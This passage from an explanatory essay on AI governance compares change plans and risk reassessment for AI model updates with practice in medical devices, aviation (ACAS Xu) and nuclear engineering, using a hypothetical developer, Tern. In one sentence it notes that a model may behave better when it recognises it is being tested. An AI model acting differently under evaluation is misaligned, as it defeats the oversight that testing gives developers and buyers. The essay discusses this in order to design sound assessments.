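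Tern could also write a change plan. AI developers' triggers mostly specify when to test, while a change plan also specifies the test, the pass mark and what happens after a failure. Tern's plan might allow it to add programming data if the new model's break-in score stays within a set margin of the last fully assessed model's score, and commit it to keep selling the old model if the score doesn't. The plan wouldn't cover command access, so adding that would require a full assessment.

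EU law already has a similar arrangement for high-risk AI systems. A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the legal requirements, and providers don't need a new one for changes they defined in advance during the first. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how precisely providers must define these changes. A provider could describe them so broadly that almost any update would be exempt.

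Tern could adopt a fixed limit like EPRI's by forbidding its staff to switch off every safeguard against cyberattacks at the same time on a public service, whatever the estimated risk. The experience with ACAS Xu is relevant to small models trained to imitate larger ones, such as Tern Mini. Tern should compare Tern Mini's answers with the larger model's and also run both models through complete simulated tasks, because a small share of different answers could cause most of the harm.

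### Where the comparison fails

ACAS Xu works because seven numbers describe an encounter well enough to choose the advice. Nobody has an equally short description of what people might ask a general-purpose model. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, compared with 120 million points in the ACAS Xu table. Most of those strings are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list.

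The nearest stored entry is also a poor guide to a new request to an AI system. Two aircraft encounters that differ by a few feet usually need the same advice, but "scan our network for weaknesses" and "scan their network for weaknesses" differ by one word and may need opposite answers. Attackers search for wordings that a developer missed. Formal proof has a related problem because engineers can define "another aircraft is close" in numbers but have no such definition of a harmful answer.

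Nuclear engineers have a list of components and can use operating records to estimate how often each one fails. AI developers have no such list or failure rates for the inner workings of a model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, which a pump cannot do. Developers can still recalculate risk after a change, as nuclear engineers do, but they shouldn't expect the results to be as precise.

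Medical change plans depend on a stated intended use. A general-purpose model doesn't have one, but a buyer can supply it. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise referral letters can describe the letters, decide which errors matter and have doctors mark a few hundred summaries. When the supplier releases an update, the hospital can test it on the same letters, plus some recent ones, before switching. The hospital can return to the old version only if the supplier still offers it, so the contract should require the supplier to keep it available.
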